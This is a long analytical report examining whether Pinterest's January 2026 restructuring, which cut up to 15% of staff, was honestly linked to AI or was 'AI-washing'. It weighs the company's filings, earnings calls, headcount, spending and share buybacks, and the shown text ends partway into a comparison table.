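# Pinterest's January 2026 layoffs and the charge of AI-washing

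## Pinterest before the cut, and what AI-washing means

On 27 January 2026 Pinterest, the company behind the image-search and shopping app, disclosed in a filing a restructuring plan to cut less than 15% of its workforce and close some offices by the end of September. The company linked the plan to moving resources into AI-focused roles and products, among other aims, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Pinterest layoffs reveal AI cracks in the job market*. Within days journalists were citing Pinterest in articles about "AI-washing", which means presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Judging that charge requires knowing how Pinterest's business stood when it made the decision, and what it would mean for AI to be the reason.

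### The business in late 2025

People use Pinterest to find pictures of things they might buy, cook, wear or build, and save them to collections called boards. The service is free, and PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, describes it as a place for planning and inspiration more than for social networking. Pinterest wrote in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November, that advertising brings in "substantially all" of its revenue. Much of that money comes from a small number of advertisers, notably retailers and makers of packaged consumer goods. Most advertisers have no long-term commitment, so they can spend less from one quarter to the next. Pinterest competes for their budgets with Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Google, Amazon and others, several of which have more users and far more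 money for research.

Bill Ready joined Pinterest from Google as chief executive in June 2022. Users had long found goods on Pinterest and bought them elsewhere, and Fortune (2022) interpreted his appointment as a sign that the board wanted more of the shopping business. Mehta (2023) reported in TechCrunch that Pinterest cut jobs in December 2022 and again a few weeks later. According to Bloomberg, the second round cut about 150 jobs, less than 5% of a workforce of roughly 4,000, and was part of a wave of cost-cutting at technology companies that had expanded fast. A Pinterest spokeswoman referred to "organizational changes". Pinterest later resumed hiring, and by 30 September 2025 it had 5,205 employees, about 30% more than in late 2022.

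Pinterest was doing well on most measures when it reported its third-quarter results on 4 November 2025. In its call with analysts that day, Pinterest (2025) announced 600 million monthly users, up 12% in a year, and revenue of $1.049 billion, up 17%. It made a net profit of $92 million in the quarter and held about $2.7 billion in cash and securities. It later reported full-year revenue of $4.2 billion for 2025, up 16%, and 619 million monthly users.

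The weak spot was North America, where revenue grew by only 9%. The United States and Canada had 103 million of the 600 million users but supplied $786 million of the revenue, about three-quarters. Users there brought in an average of $7.64 each over the quarter, compared with 21 cents in the markets outside North America and Europe, where the number of users was growing fastest. Pinterest showed 54% more advertisements than a year earlier, at prices 24% lower. Its chief financial officer, Julia Donnelly, attributed the fall in prices mainly to the growing share of advertisements in those cheaper markets.

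Donnelly then forecast holiday-quarter revenue of $1.313 billion to $1.338 billion, or growth of 14% to 16%. She said that larger US retailers were spending less on advertising because tariffs had squeezed their profit margins, and that a new tariff on home furnishings would add to the problem. Ready added that these retailers had cut ad spending across the industry, but that Pinterest's focus on shopping made it more dependent on them than other platforms were.

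The next day the shares fell $7.16, or 21.8%, to close at $25.75. These figures come from *Pinterest, Inc*, a notice from the law firm Glancy Law seeking investors for a class action against the company, but they agree with the press coverage. Bloomberg's *Pinterest Shares Drop on Weak Holiday-Quarter Sales Forecast* (2025) called the drop the steepest in more than three years. It was more than twice the fall that followed the job cuts in January 2026.

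The forecast's midpoint was only about 1% below the $1.34 billion that analysts expected, so investors were probably reacting to something larger than one quarter's shortfall. Chakravarty, reporting for Reuters, described a fear that Pinterest was struggling to find new sources of growth. Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Reddit had just reported strong advertising revenue in the same economy and under the same tariffs. Retailers, she wrote, preferred Instagram, Facebook and TikTok for the holiday season because of their huge audiences and advanced AI tools. Pinterest's exposure to large retailers, which Ready had pointed to, partly explains the difference. But he also conceded on the call that the largest platforms were many years into building their AI-driven advertising systems, while Pinterest was only a couple of years into its own. So AI was already a competitive problem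 for Pinterest, and the company had a business reason to spend money on it, before anyone there gave AI as a reason for cutting jobs.

Nothing in the November call suggested layoffs. Donnelly told analysts that the main investment in the coming quarter would be more staff, both in research and development to support AI and other products and in the global sales team. Asked about 2026, she said management was still reviewing its plans. The restructuring plan came twelve weeks later. Either a weak advertising outlook or a decision to pay for AI in a different way could explain the change, and the dates alone don't show which.

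### What counts as AI-washing

The term "AI-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, explains that critics first used it of companies that claimed to use AI when they did not. Writers have applied it to layoffs more recently, and their definitions differ. On 2 February, Fortune (2026) defined it narrowly as falsely attributing a reduction in staff to AI. The market research firm Forrester, in a January report that the Times article quotes, defined it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future A.I. implementation". Another Fortune (2026) article, published on 10 February, also applied the term to layoffs made "in premature anticipation of AI efficiency gains".

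The difference matters for a case like Pinterest's. On the broadest usage, a company is guilty of AI-washing even if it honestly expects AI to take over some work and dismisses people too early, which confuses a bad forecast with a misleading explanation. On the narrower meaning adopted here, the charge is that the company presented AI as the reason and that the real reason was something else, such as falling sales, earlier over-hiring or a move to cheaper labour abroad. For example, *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reported in November that unions in Australia accuse the airline Qantas of using AI as cover for sending some of its corporate work overseas while it cuts 850 jobs.

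Executives have an obvious motive to blame layoffs on AI. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that doing so sends a "very investor-friendly message", far more so than admitting that the business is struggling. In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were trying to pass layoffs off as good news, and concluded that "firms don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026).

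The best-known statistics on AI job cuts cannot settle whether Oxford Economics was right, because they record the reasons employers give, whether or not those reasons are true. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work, counted 54,694 job cuts that US employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2025, against 245,086 blamed on market and economic conditions (*Challenger Report*, 2025). Its 2026 count of cuts blamed on AI had reached 112,000 by August, according to a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times (2026). Such counts would be likely to rise if either honest attributions or AI-washing became more common.

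### Three ways a cut can be about AI

"We cut these jobs because of AI" can mean at least three things, and each would leave different traces.

The most familiar is substitution, in which a company cuts a job because AI now does the work. An online furniture shop, for example, might employ 40 people to write product descriptions. In spring it installs a language model to draft them. By autumn eight of the writers can check all the drafts, and the shop dismisses the other 32. Its explanation is credible if the model was in regular use before the dismissals rather than on trial, if the cuts fell on the people whose work it does and not also on the warehouse and the finance office, and if the shop goes on publishing as many descriptions without soon advertising for writers again. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a simple version of this test from Challenger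 and the labour-data company Lightcast, which hold that a layoff plan must name the work AI changes.

Real cases are rarely as clear as the furniture shop. The software company Salesforce comes fairly close. It cut 4,000 customer support positions, and a Forrester analyst told the Financial Times that boards are now pushing to automate that kind of work. Jack Dorsey's explanation for cutting 4,000 workers at the payments company Block is harder to check. He argued that a much smaller team using the company's new tools could do more, which could be true even if AI had not taken over any one person's job. If software makes every engineer a little faster, a company can manage with fewer engineers, and the evidence has to come from the whole team's output.

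Revenue per employee is a poor test of whether AI has replaced workers, because it jumps after almost any large layoff. A better test is whether the affected team still does the same amount of work, to the same standard, some months later. Oxford Economics applied a similar test to the whole economy. If AI were automating large numbers of jobs, productivity growth should be speeding up, and in January the firm found that it wasn't. That is evidence against mass substitution at the time, but it doesn't show what happened inside any one company.

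In reallocation, by contrast, a company cuts jobs to pay for AI staff, computing or products. For example, a travel-booking firm might close its printed magazine, dismiss the 60 people who made it, and spend the $8 million a year it saves on machine-learning engineers and rented computing power. Software hasn't replaced those 60 people, because the firm no longer produces a magazine. Whether AI could write travel articles therefore doesn't bear on whether the firm cut the jobs to fund AI.

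If a company cuts jobs to fund AI, its spending on AI hiring and computing should rise afterwards, by an amount that bears some relation to the saving. If that spending stays flat while the saving goes into profit or share repurchases (buying back its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders), the explanation is doubtful. Atlassian, a software company, clearly gave this explanation in March 2026, when it said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Autodesk, which makes design software, also spoke of redirecting investment towards AI when it announced 1,000 job losses in January, most of them in sales. Amazon is a less straightforward example because it has given the reduction of bureaucracy as the reason for most of its recent cuts, while most analysts, according to the Times article, think it is freeing up money for data centres and other AI investment.

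Even good accounts can show payroll falling and AI spending rising without showing that one paid for the other. A company with fast-growing revenue can hire AI engineers and keep its sales staff. One with a disappointing forecast may feel that it has to choose, and then both "we are moving money to AI" and "sales were weak" are true. Pinterest had $2.7 billion in hand and could have afforded both the engineers and the sales staff for some time. But it had also promised investors a profit margin of 30% to 34%, on a measure that leaves out share-based pay and some other costs, and managers intent on that target might well treat payroll as a fixed sum to divide up.

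In an anticipatory cut, a company removes jobs because its managers expect AI to do the work later. For example, an insurer might dismiss 300 claims clerks in March because it has ordered a system, due the following year, that should handle routine claims. The remaining clerks work overtime until it arrives. The lack of a working tool would seriously undermine a claim of substitution, but it is expected in an anticipatory cut. The useful evidence is what managers had when they made the decision, such as a signed contract, pilot results, or an estimate of which tasks the system would take over and when. There is good reason to doubt the expectation if it first appears in the press release, or if the jobs involve little that the system could plausibly handle.

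Much of the criticism of AI layoffs is aimed at this kind of cut. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told the Times that companies say they expect to introduce AI that will take over the jobs, "But it hasn't happened yet." Forrester likewise objected that many companies announcing such layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to fill the roles. These are fair grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that managers disbelieved their own forecast. A later failure of the technology wouldn't prove it either, since people can be sincerely wrong. For comparison, executives in the US and Europe surveyed for a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper expected AI to reduce headcount by just 0.7% over three years. A technology company might reasonably expect more than the average firm, but a cut approaching 15% on expectation alone would still be far out of line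 with that figure and would warrant a look at the planning behind it.

One restructuring can combine all of these. A company might close a support desk because a chatbot now answers the questions, shrink its sales team to pay for engineers, and close a regional office that was losing money. An announcement that attributes all three cuts to AI would be accurate about the support desk, defensible about the sales team and misleading about the office. A list of the jobs cut, and of what happened to the work and the salary money afterwards, is therefore more useful than any general statement of the company's reasons.

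## What Pinterest said about the cut

Pinterest gave its official reasons for the restructuring plan in two paragraphs of a *Form 8-K* (2026), the report that a US listed company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) soon after a major event. Its chief legal officer, Wanji Walcott, signed the filing. Pinterest filed it under Item 2.05, which covers the costs of closing or shrinking parts of a business. SEC rules for that item require a company to describe the plan, the facts and circumstances that led to it, and its likely cost and completion date.

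In a filing dated 27 January 2026, Pinterest listed 22 January as the date of the earliest event and 26 January as the day it announced the "board-approved" plan. It did not say what happened on the 22nd. A company must report under Item 2.05 once its board or authorised officers commit it to a plan, usually within four business days, so the board probably approved the plan on the 22nd. The filing does not indicate when managers began planning the cut.

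### The size of the plan

Pinterest expected the plan to affect "less than 15%" of its workforce but didn't say how many jobs that was. Reporters' estimates varied with the headcount they used. Singh's Reuters report, *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI* (2026), calculated "less than 780" positions from the 5,205 full-time employees Pinterest had in September 2025. Storyboard18's *Pinterest to cut nearly 15% of workforce* (2026) repeated TechCrunch's estimate of roughly 700, which is 15% of the 4,666 people Pinterest employed at the end of 2024. Engadget's *Pinterest is conducting a massive round of layoffs* (2026) calculated 675 from 4,500 employees "as of April".

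The Reuters figure is the best of these, because Pinterest's workforce had grown by more than 500 since the end of 2024. Associated Press' *Pinterest will lay off 15% of its workforce* (2026) supports it with a company-confirmed headcount of about 5,200 at the end of 2025. But all of these figures are upper limits. A cut of 12%, for instance, would also be "less than 15%" and would mean about 620 jobs. Some reporters presented the upper limit as the actual size of the cut. PPC Land's *pinterest cuts 780 jobs while investors question the ai pivot strategy* did so in its headline, and by mid-February Reuters' *Pinterest forecasts downbeat revenue as it battles for digital ad dollars* (2026) was describing a cut of "about 15%".

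Official layoff notices give firmer numbers, but only for California, where large employers must warn the state and their staff about two months before a mass layoff. The notices collected by layofftracker.us are dated 27 January and cover 118 Pinterest jobs due to end on 31 March: 98 in San Francisco, 16 in Palo Alto and 4 held by remote workers. CaliforniaWarn's *Pinterest Layoffs* has the same figures for the two offices. The first notices in Pinterest's home state therefore covered less than a sixth of the 780 ceiling. The other cuts may have been made in other states and abroad, or later in the year, or Pinterest may have stopped well short of 15%.

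The plan also included "office space reductions". Singh said these were smaller offices that Pinterest had gained through acquisitions. Closing such offices is normal after an acquisition, and AI is not needed to explain it.

Pinterest estimated the total cost at $35 million to $45 million before tax, mostly in cash, but had recorded $47.1 million by the end of March. It said it would exclude these charges from adjusted EBITDA, the profit measure behind its margin target, so lower payroll would improve that measure without the one-off cost counting against it. Pinterest aimed to finish by 30 September 2026, subject to local law and to consultation, which some countries require before an employer can dismiss staff.

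### The reasons given in January

Pinterest said the cuts supported its "transformation initiatives" and named three of them. It was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and ...", prioritising AI-powered products, and speeding up changes to its "sales and go-to-market approach", meaning how it assigns sales staff to customers and sets their targets and pay.

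In the filing, Pinterest described a reallocation towards AI. It did not claim that AI had taken over the work of the people it was dismissing, or predict that AI would do so later, and it named no task that software now did in their place. "Teams that drive AI adoption" may be teams that get their colleagues to use AI tools, and managers may have hoped that the tools would eventually save labour, but Pinterest did not give that as a reason for the cut.

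Pinterest did not connect its sales aim with AI, and its dependence on large retailers was reason enough to reorganise sales. By Pinterest's own account, then, AI was only part of the reason for the cut. Pinterest introduced its list of aims with "including but not limited to", which allowed for other reasons, such as weak advertising or surplus managers. It did not rank the aims or say how many jobs were cut for any of them.

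Pinterest said that although staffing would fall "in the near term", it planned to reinvest in "key development areas and strategic opportunities". If that meant hiring, it would fit poorly with the idea that AI had replaced the workers, since a company whose software has taken over the work has less need to rebuild. But the money could also go to computing, marketing or an acquisition, and Pinterest gave neither an amount nor a date. It also classed the plans among forward-looking statements that "are only predictions", and accepted no duty to update them unless the law required it.

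A spokesperson gave a simpler account in a statement published in CBS News' *Pinterest cites artificial intelligence in laying off 15% of workforce* (2026). The spokesperson said Pinterest was reorganising to deliver on an "AI-forward strategy, which includes hiring AI-proficient talent", and "as a result" had decided to say goodbye to some employees. This presents the AI strategy as the cause of the dismissals, which is a stronger claim than the one in the filing, and the passage doesn't mention sales. But it still describes employees losing their jobs to other people, who could build AI or work with it. The departing staff could fairly have read it as a comment on their skills.

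### What executives told investors

Investors got more detail on 12 February, when Pinterest reported its results for the last quarter of 2025. In the *PINS Q4 2025 Transcript*, Donnelly described the restructuring as steps to "simplify how we operate, reduce layers, and increase efficiency", which would free up money for AI and the sales changes. Reducing layers, which Pinterest had not mentioned in January, means having fewer managers between the top of the company and the staff who do the work. It is a common reason for layoffs, and companies gave it long before they were spending money on AI.

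Donnelly expected the restructuring to save about $100 million a year in operating expenses, and Pinterest to reinvest roughly half of that, mainly in its sales transformation and AI talent. Pinterest would also spend more on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. She put this increase at about one percentage point of revenue in 2026, or at least $42 million if revenue was no lower than in 2025. The remaining savings would roughly cover the increase, and Pinterest's profit margin would stay at about 30%, excluding the effect of an acquisition it had not yet completed.

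These figures make the reallocation claim more credible, because anyone can compare them with Pinterest's later accounts. But Donnelly did not say how Pinterest would split the reinvested half between sales and AI talent, so AI hiring could take most of that $50 million or very little of it. Her arithmetic also suggests that the margin target influenced the decision, since the job cuts allowed Pinterest to buy more chips without reporting a lower margin.

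One of her answers counts against the idea that AI had replaced the sales staff, because it showed that Pinterest was hiring people for the same roles. She told a Morgan Stanley analyst that the restructuring had affected some "frontline sellers" and some measurement staff, who show advertisers what their ads achieved. She said Pinterest was now "backfilling those roles" and that her revenue forecast allowed for the time new hires would need to become fully productive. Pinterest may have wanted people with different skills, since Ready told analysts that the sales force needed deeper technical skills.

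Ready discussed the restructuring almost entirely in terms of sales. With large retailers still spending less, he wanted to "restructure and reallocate resources" towards mid-sized and smaller advertisers and markets abroad. A new chief business officer, Lee Brown, had joined in late January to lead the work. In its results release that day, Pinterest (2026) quoted Ready on the sales overhaul and mentioned the restructuring plan only in a long list of risks. Ready came closest to saying that AI was replacing workers when he remarked on the call that it generated roughly half of Pinterest's new code, but he offered this as an example of efficiency and did not connect it with the dismissals.

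The emphasis was much the same in May. In Pinterest's *Q1 2026 Transcript* (2026), Ready again explained restructuring as a way to move faster with mid-sized, smaller and international advertisers. Donnelly said Pinterest was still adding research and development staff to support AI and other products, and was also adding sales staff. When an Oppenheimer analyst asked her about 2027 expenses after a year of higher investment and "the head count reduction", she said it was too early to discuss 2027 margins and repeated the long-term target, but did not address the job cuts. By August, Ready and Donnelly were crediting the sales changes with part of a strong quarter. Neither mentioned the January cut in the prepared remarks of Pinterest's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

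The shift of emphasis on the earnings call suggests that the sales reorganisation mattered to management at least as much as the AI aims that had made headlines. It doesn't make the January explanation false, since sales had been among the stated aims and executives naturally concentrate on revenue on an earnings call.

### From the filing to the headlines

Most people learned of the plan from news reports, several of which mentioned Pinterest's AI aims but not its sales aim. One of these, from Axios, quoted both AI aims and said that Pinterest had "directly linked cutting human roles to AI". That is loosely accurate, since a company that cuts jobs to pay for AI staff has linked the two. But Axios contrasted this statement with evidence that AI was not yet "triggering a job-apocalypse", and then cited Challenger's count as layoffs for which AI "was responsible". In that context, many readers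 would assume that AI was now doing the work of the people Pinterest dismissed, which Pinterest had not claimed.

Engadget mentioned the sales changes but guessed that they were "likely to highlight new AI initiatives", which nothing in the filing supports. CBS News included sales in its article, but its headline mentioned only AI and rounded the cut up to 15%.

Other reports stayed closer to the text. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, reported all three aims and the plan to reinvest. Singh's article for Reuters left out the sales aim but presented the AI claim as reallocation. It quoted Danni Hewson of the investment firm AJ Bell, who said many companies have to show investors "they are making cuts elsewhere" to fund AI. In the same article, published the day the plan became public, Singh wrote that two executives at the World Economic Forum had told Reuters that companies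 planning layoffs anyway would use AI as an excuse.

A critic who showed that no AI system could do the work of 700 Pinterest employees would refute the impression that Axios gave, but not the explanation in Pinterest's filing. To prove that Pinterest was AI-washing, a critic would have to show that the money did not go to AI, or that AI was minor compared with other purposes that the company played down.

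### What the filing can prove about motive

US securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors about matters important to them. This covers press statements and earnings calls as well as filings, but an officer also signs a Form 8-K, and several lawyers usually review it first. Law360's *Pinterest Top Brass Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI, Ad Claims* reports that a shareholder has accused Pinterest's leaders of making false and misleading statements about the performance of its AI products, and about advertising and tariffs. The allegations are unproven, and as Law360 summarises them, they concern how the business was doing, not why Pinterest cut jobs.

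The filing is therefore strong evidence for the facts that someone could check, such as the board's approval, the 15% ceiling, the expected cost and the deadline. It is also a fixed record of what Pinterest was prepared to claim in January. Pinterest did not claim that AI was replacing workers, and that omission matters somewhat because executives have an incentive to tell investors that AI is saving labour. Pinterest probably lacked the evidence to support such a claim. It may also have wanted to avoid provoking its staff or its users. According to techyes' *Pinterest layoffs cuts 15 percent ai transformation* (2026), many users had complained about AI-generated content on the site.

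The filing is much weaker evidence of motive. The SEC does not verify a company's stated reasons before publishing a Form 8-K. Proving that a stated purpose was false would require board papers, budgets or emails showing what directors and managers believed at the time.

Pinterest's phrase "reallocating resources" would also be true of two very different decisions. The directors could have first decided to cut $100 million in costs because advertising was weak, then chosen to spend half of it on AI and sales. Or they could have first decided to hire AI engineers and buy chips, then looked for jobs to cut to pay for them. AI would have led to the layoffs only in the second case. Only Pinterest's internal papers from before 22 January could show which decision came first.

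## What the accounts and headcount show

In February, Pinterest put figures on its claim to be moving resources to AI. Donnelly expected the restructuring plan to save about $100 million a year, roughly half of which Pinterest would reinvest in sales and AI talent. She also expected spending on AI chips to rise by about one percentage point of revenue. Readers can compare these expectations with the company's results for the first half of 2026, which include firm totals for severance, research, sales and computing. The results are less precise about how many people left, and they have no separate line for AI.

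### What the plan cost

Pinterest recorded restructuring charges of $47.1 million for January to March. Severance and other personnel costs made up $36.2 million, pay in the company's own shares $9.3 million, and giving up office space $1.6 million. The quarter's charges exceeded $45 million, the top of January's estimate for the whole plan, and Pinterest raised that estimate to between $59.6 million and $69.6 million.

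Another $14.3 million followed in the second quarter, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest Europe ad growth drops to 12 after regulators hit Asian sellers* (2026). Severance and similar staff costs made up $8.0 million of it, share-based pay $4.8 million and offices $1.6 million. The total was $61.4 million by the end of June, and Pinterest still expected a final total of no more than $69.6 million. If the plan ended on 30 September within that limit, the third quarter added at most $8.2 million.

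In its note on the restructuring, Pinterest gave no reason for the increase. It still described the cut as "less than 15%", so the higher cost may not mean that more people lost their jobs. The staff who left may have served longer than Pinterest first assumed, or more of them may have worked in countries where dismissal is expensive. Offices accounted for only about 5% of the charges to June, so this was overwhelmingly a plan to cut staff.

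The charges also give a rough idea of how many people left. Severance and other personnel costs came to $44.2 million by June, which is about $57,000 each for 780 people or $110,000 each for 400. The lower average looks more like a normal severance package, but generous terms or many senior staff could produce the higher one.

Employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested shares, which the company has promised them but they have not yet earned. In the first quarter, Pinterest's employees forfeited 4.0 million such shares, about a tenth of those outstanding at the start of the year. This suggests that the departures were substantial, but it doesn't show how many people were laid off, because some of those who left will have resigned and senior staff hold more shares than junior staff.

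### Why headcount rose after the cut

Pinterest reported 5,287 employees on 31 March 2026, about 90 more than the roughly 5,200 it had at the end of December, before the layoffs began.

An acquisition probably explains the increase. On 17 February, Pinterest bought tvScientific, which sells advertising on internet-connected televisions, for $465.1 million, mostly in cash. tvScientific's employees then became part of Pinterest's headcount. Pinterest had announced the deal on 11 December, so it was already committed to the purchase when it disclosed the job cuts.

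On Pinterest's August earnings call, Donnelly gave percentage changes in headcount for June instead of a total (Pinterest, 2026). Including tvScientific's staff, headcount was 3% higher than a year earlier. Excluding them, it was lower than a year earlier and 6% lower than at the end of 2025. A 6% fall from the end-2025 figure of 5,200 leaves about 4,890 people, some 310 fewer than before the cut.

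If the rest of the company had shrunk over the year while the total grew by 3%, tvScientific must have supplied more than all of that growth, which means at least 150 people or so. Pinterest was expanding during 2025, so it probably employed no more people that June than the 5,205 it had in September. Adding 3% to 5,205 gives about 5,360, so tvScientific could have supplied at most roughly 470 people. Even the low estimate of 150 is more than the increase of 90 in March, so Pinterest's headcount would have fallen without tvScientific.

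Headcount fell by 310, much less than the 780 jobs that 15% would represent, which was the upper limit for the cuts. New hiring may account for part of the gap. Donnelly had said in February that Pinterest was replacing some of the sales staff it had cut, and in May that it was adding people in research and sales. If Pinterest dismissed 700 people, it must have hired about 390 more than it lost through ordinary resignations. If it dismissed 400, it must have hired only about 90 more. PPC Land reported that the plan "cut approximately 780 roles" and produced the 6% reduction, but both can be true only if Pinterest hired several hundred people in the meantime.

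Several hundred new hires would mean that Pinterest was largely exchanging one set of employees for another, as it had said it would. A small cut with little hiring would look more like ordinary cost control. Total headcount doesn't show which happened, or whether the new hires were AI engineers or sales staff.

Notice periods could also have kept the March figure up. The 118 California jobs in the layoff notices were due to end on 31 March, the day of the count, and staff in countries that require consultation may have left later. But Pinterest described its unpaid liabilities under the plan as "not material" on that date, so it had already paid nearly all the severance it had recorded. People waiting to leave were probably a small part of the total, although the $8.0 million of personnel costs in the second quarter suggests that some left later.

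The counts may not be comparable. Reuters described the 5,205 people in September as full-time employees, while Pinterest's first-quarter report referred only to "headcount". The December figure is also rounded. These differences could easily amount to a few dozen people, so the apparent rise of 90 is weak evidence that the workforce grew. The 6% fall that Donnelly reported is a better guide because she used comparable figures.

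### Where spending rose

Pinterest spent $380.8 million on research and development in the first quarter, 15% more than a year earlier. This seems the most likely place to find the money it promised to AI, but Pinterest attributed the increase mainly to $21.2 million more in share-based pay and a 15% rise in other personnel expenses "due to higher headcount".

But the comparison is with early 2025, and Pinterest added more than 500 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2025. Much of the extra cost was probably pay for people hired before the cut. The research budget also covers all of Pinterest's engineers and product developers, whether or not they work on AI. Revenue grew faster than research spending, which fell from 39% of revenue to 38%.

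Sales and marketing spending rose 25% in the same quarter, to $317.9 million. The contrast is greater without share-based pay, which depends heavily on when a company grants shares and at what price. Without it, sales and marketing cost about $55 million more than a year earlier, and research and development about $28 million more.

Excluding share-based pay, sales and marketing costs again rose more than research and development costs in the second quarter, by about $49 million compared with about $24 million. PPC Land reported that total research and development costs rose 25%, to $451.0 million, and sales and marketing costs rose 20%, to $374.3 million, but share-based pay accounted for $66.6 million of the increase in research and development.

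Excluding share-based pay, Pinterest added about twice as much to sales and marketing as to research in both quarters. Some of the money went on an advertising campaign for Pinterest, and both totals include costs that came with tvScientific. Even so, the figures support the impression from the earnings calls that the sales overhaul was at least as important to management as hiring for AI.

Share-based pay could still include a large investment in AI talent, since technology companies often pay sought-after engineers in shares. It was about $141 million higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, more than the restructuring was meant to save in a full year. In April alone, Pinterest granted employees share awards worth $881.5 million, a cost it will spread over several years.

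In August, a Bank of America analyst asked Donnelly why share-based pay had increased and how it would change as Pinterest invested in AI talent. Donnelly attributed the increase to the annual round of awards, the timing of the expense and the low share price, which meant that Pinterest had to issue more shares to keep its pay competitive. She didn't attribute any of it to AI hiring. Share-based pay also doesn't count against Pinterest's margin target, so the company could pay AI engineers in shares without cutting other jobs to meet that target.

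Computing costs are better evidence of a move towards AI. Pinterest rents most of its computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and bought only $16.3 million of property and equipment in the first quarter. It therefore records the cost of extra AI chips mainly under "cost of revenue", along with the ordinary cost of running the site.

Cost of revenue rose by 20% in the first quarter, which Pinterest attributed mainly to more users and more activity. In the second quarter it rose by 27%, to $257.4 million, while revenue grew by 18%. Donnelly gave tvScientific and additional chips as the reasons. If the cost had grown at the same rate as revenue, it would have been about $18 million lower, or about 1.5% of revenue. That is in line with her February forecast of one percentage point for chips alone, although she didn't say how much of the increase came from tvScientific.

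Donnelly also explained the job cuts more fully in August, when a Goldman Sachs analyst asked about future margins and the scope for reducing headcount. She said the restructuring had been about "creating capacity to invest", including in AI, and that Pinterest was now directing more of its investment to chips and internal AI tools and being careful about where it added staff. In January, the company's spokesperson had instead emphasised hiring "AI-proficient talent". Moving money from salaries to computing would still be reallocation, and it is consistent with a smaller workforce and a larger computing bill. But Donnelly gave this explanation six months after the cuts, when she already knew how the spending had turned out.

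### The Amazon commitment

In May 2026, Pinterest agreed to buy at least $4.0 billion of cloud services from AWS by May 2031. It must pay the difference if it buys less. The size of the agreement alone does not show that it is an AI investment or that the job cuts paid for it.

Pinterest would have needed a new agreement soon anyway. In 2021, it committed to spending at least $3.25 billion with AWS by April 2029, and by 31 March 2026 it had only $107.6 million left to spend. It had almost used up an eight-year commitment in five years, at an average of about $630 million a year. The new minimum averages $800 million a year, about 27% more. A company whose revenue is growing by 18% a year could reach that level of spending in a couple of years without any special effort in AI.

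The agreement also covers more than AI. Pinterest depends on AWS for most of its computing, storage and data transfer, and PPC Land reported that the deal includes Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors as well as its Trainium chips, which are designed for AI. The commitment is therefore good evidence that Pinterest expects to use a lot of computing power over the next five years, but much weaker evidence about why it cut jobs in January.

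### Share repurchases and the Elliott notes

Pinterest's largest use of cash in early 2026 was buying back its own shares, which was unrelated to AI or sales. It spent about $1.98 billion on buybacks in the first quarter, compared with $175 million in the same quarter of 2025. Shares outstanding fell by about 14% in three months. Pinterest (2026) put the repurchases in the headline of its first-quarter results, alongside revenue growth and record users.

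The cash flow statement in that release shows where the money came from. During the quarter, Pinterest paid $1.95 billion for shares, $447 million for tvScientific (net of the cash it acquired), and $69 million for taxes on employees' shares, about $2.46 billion in total. The business generated $312 million after equipment purchases, and borrowing brought in $985 million. Pinterest took most of the rest from its cash and securities, which fell from $2.47 billion to $1.30 billion.

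Pinterest borrowed the money by selling $1.0 billion of convertible notes to the investment firm Elliott on 5 March. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for payment linked to the share price, which in this case is worth doing if the shares rise above the conversion price of about $22.72. The notes pay 1.75% interest a year and fall due in 2031. Elliott also has a say in the company, because one of its partners, Marc Steinberg, sits on Pinterest's board.

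Pinterest is unlikely to have dismissed people directly to pay for the repurchases. A saving of $100 million a year is $25 million a quarter, and the first-quarter restructuring charges were almost twice that, so the job cuts had probably not yet produced a net saving when Pinterest bought the shares. Most of the money came from Elliott and from Pinterest's own reserves.

However, the repurchases suggest that Pinterest could have afforded to invest in AI without cutting jobs. Its spending on buybacks in a single quarter was nearly 20 times the expected annual saving. Interest on the Elliott notes alone is $17.5 million a year, about a third of the $50 million that Pinterest planned to reinvest in sales and AI talent.

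Pinterest's defenders could reply that a company can spend its reserves only once but has to pay salaries every year. It is reasonable to fund a permanent increase in computing costs with a permanent cut elsewhere. The margin target adds to the pressure because the profit measure behind it counts most salary and computing costs, but not share repurchases or interest. Spending $100 million on engineers would therefore reduce the margin, while spending $2 billion on repurchases would not. If managers felt they had to choose between staff and computing, it was because of their own target, not a shortage of cash.

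In August, after revenue beat expectations, Donnelly raised the forecast margin for 2026 from about 29% to about 30%. Pinterest could have spent the extra money on AI or on keeping more staff and still met its earlier forecast, but it let at least part of the gain go to profit.

Pinterest's results were weaker under standard accounting rules, which count share-based pay and restructuring charges as costs. The company lost $73.6 million in the first quarter and $46.7 million in the second. dpa-AFX's *Pinterest Inc. Reveals Drop In Q3 Bottom Line* (2026) put its third-quarter profit at $21.5 million, down from $92 million a year earlier. Other costs had more than offset any savings from the job cuts.

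### How far the savings could go

For comparison with these sums, suppose each job cost Pinterest $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits and shares. Cutting 700 to 780 jobs would then save $210 million to $234 million a year.

That is more than twice Donnelly's estimate of $100 million, but the difference may come from share-based pay, which she usually leaves out when she discusses expenses. In the first quarter, share-based pay cost Pinterest the equivalent of about $168,000 a year per employee. Subtracting that from the assumed $300,000 leaves $132,000 per job, or $92 million to $103 million for 700 to 780 jobs. Her estimate would then fit a cut close to the 15% ceiling. If she did include share-based pay, $100 million would correspond to only about 330 jobs at $300,000 each. Both calculations use averages, and engineers tend to receive more of their pay in shares than sales staff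 do.

The table compares the assumed saving and Donnelly's estimate with the main uses of cash.

| Use of cash | Amount | Against an assumed saving of $210–234 million a year | Against Donnelly's $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
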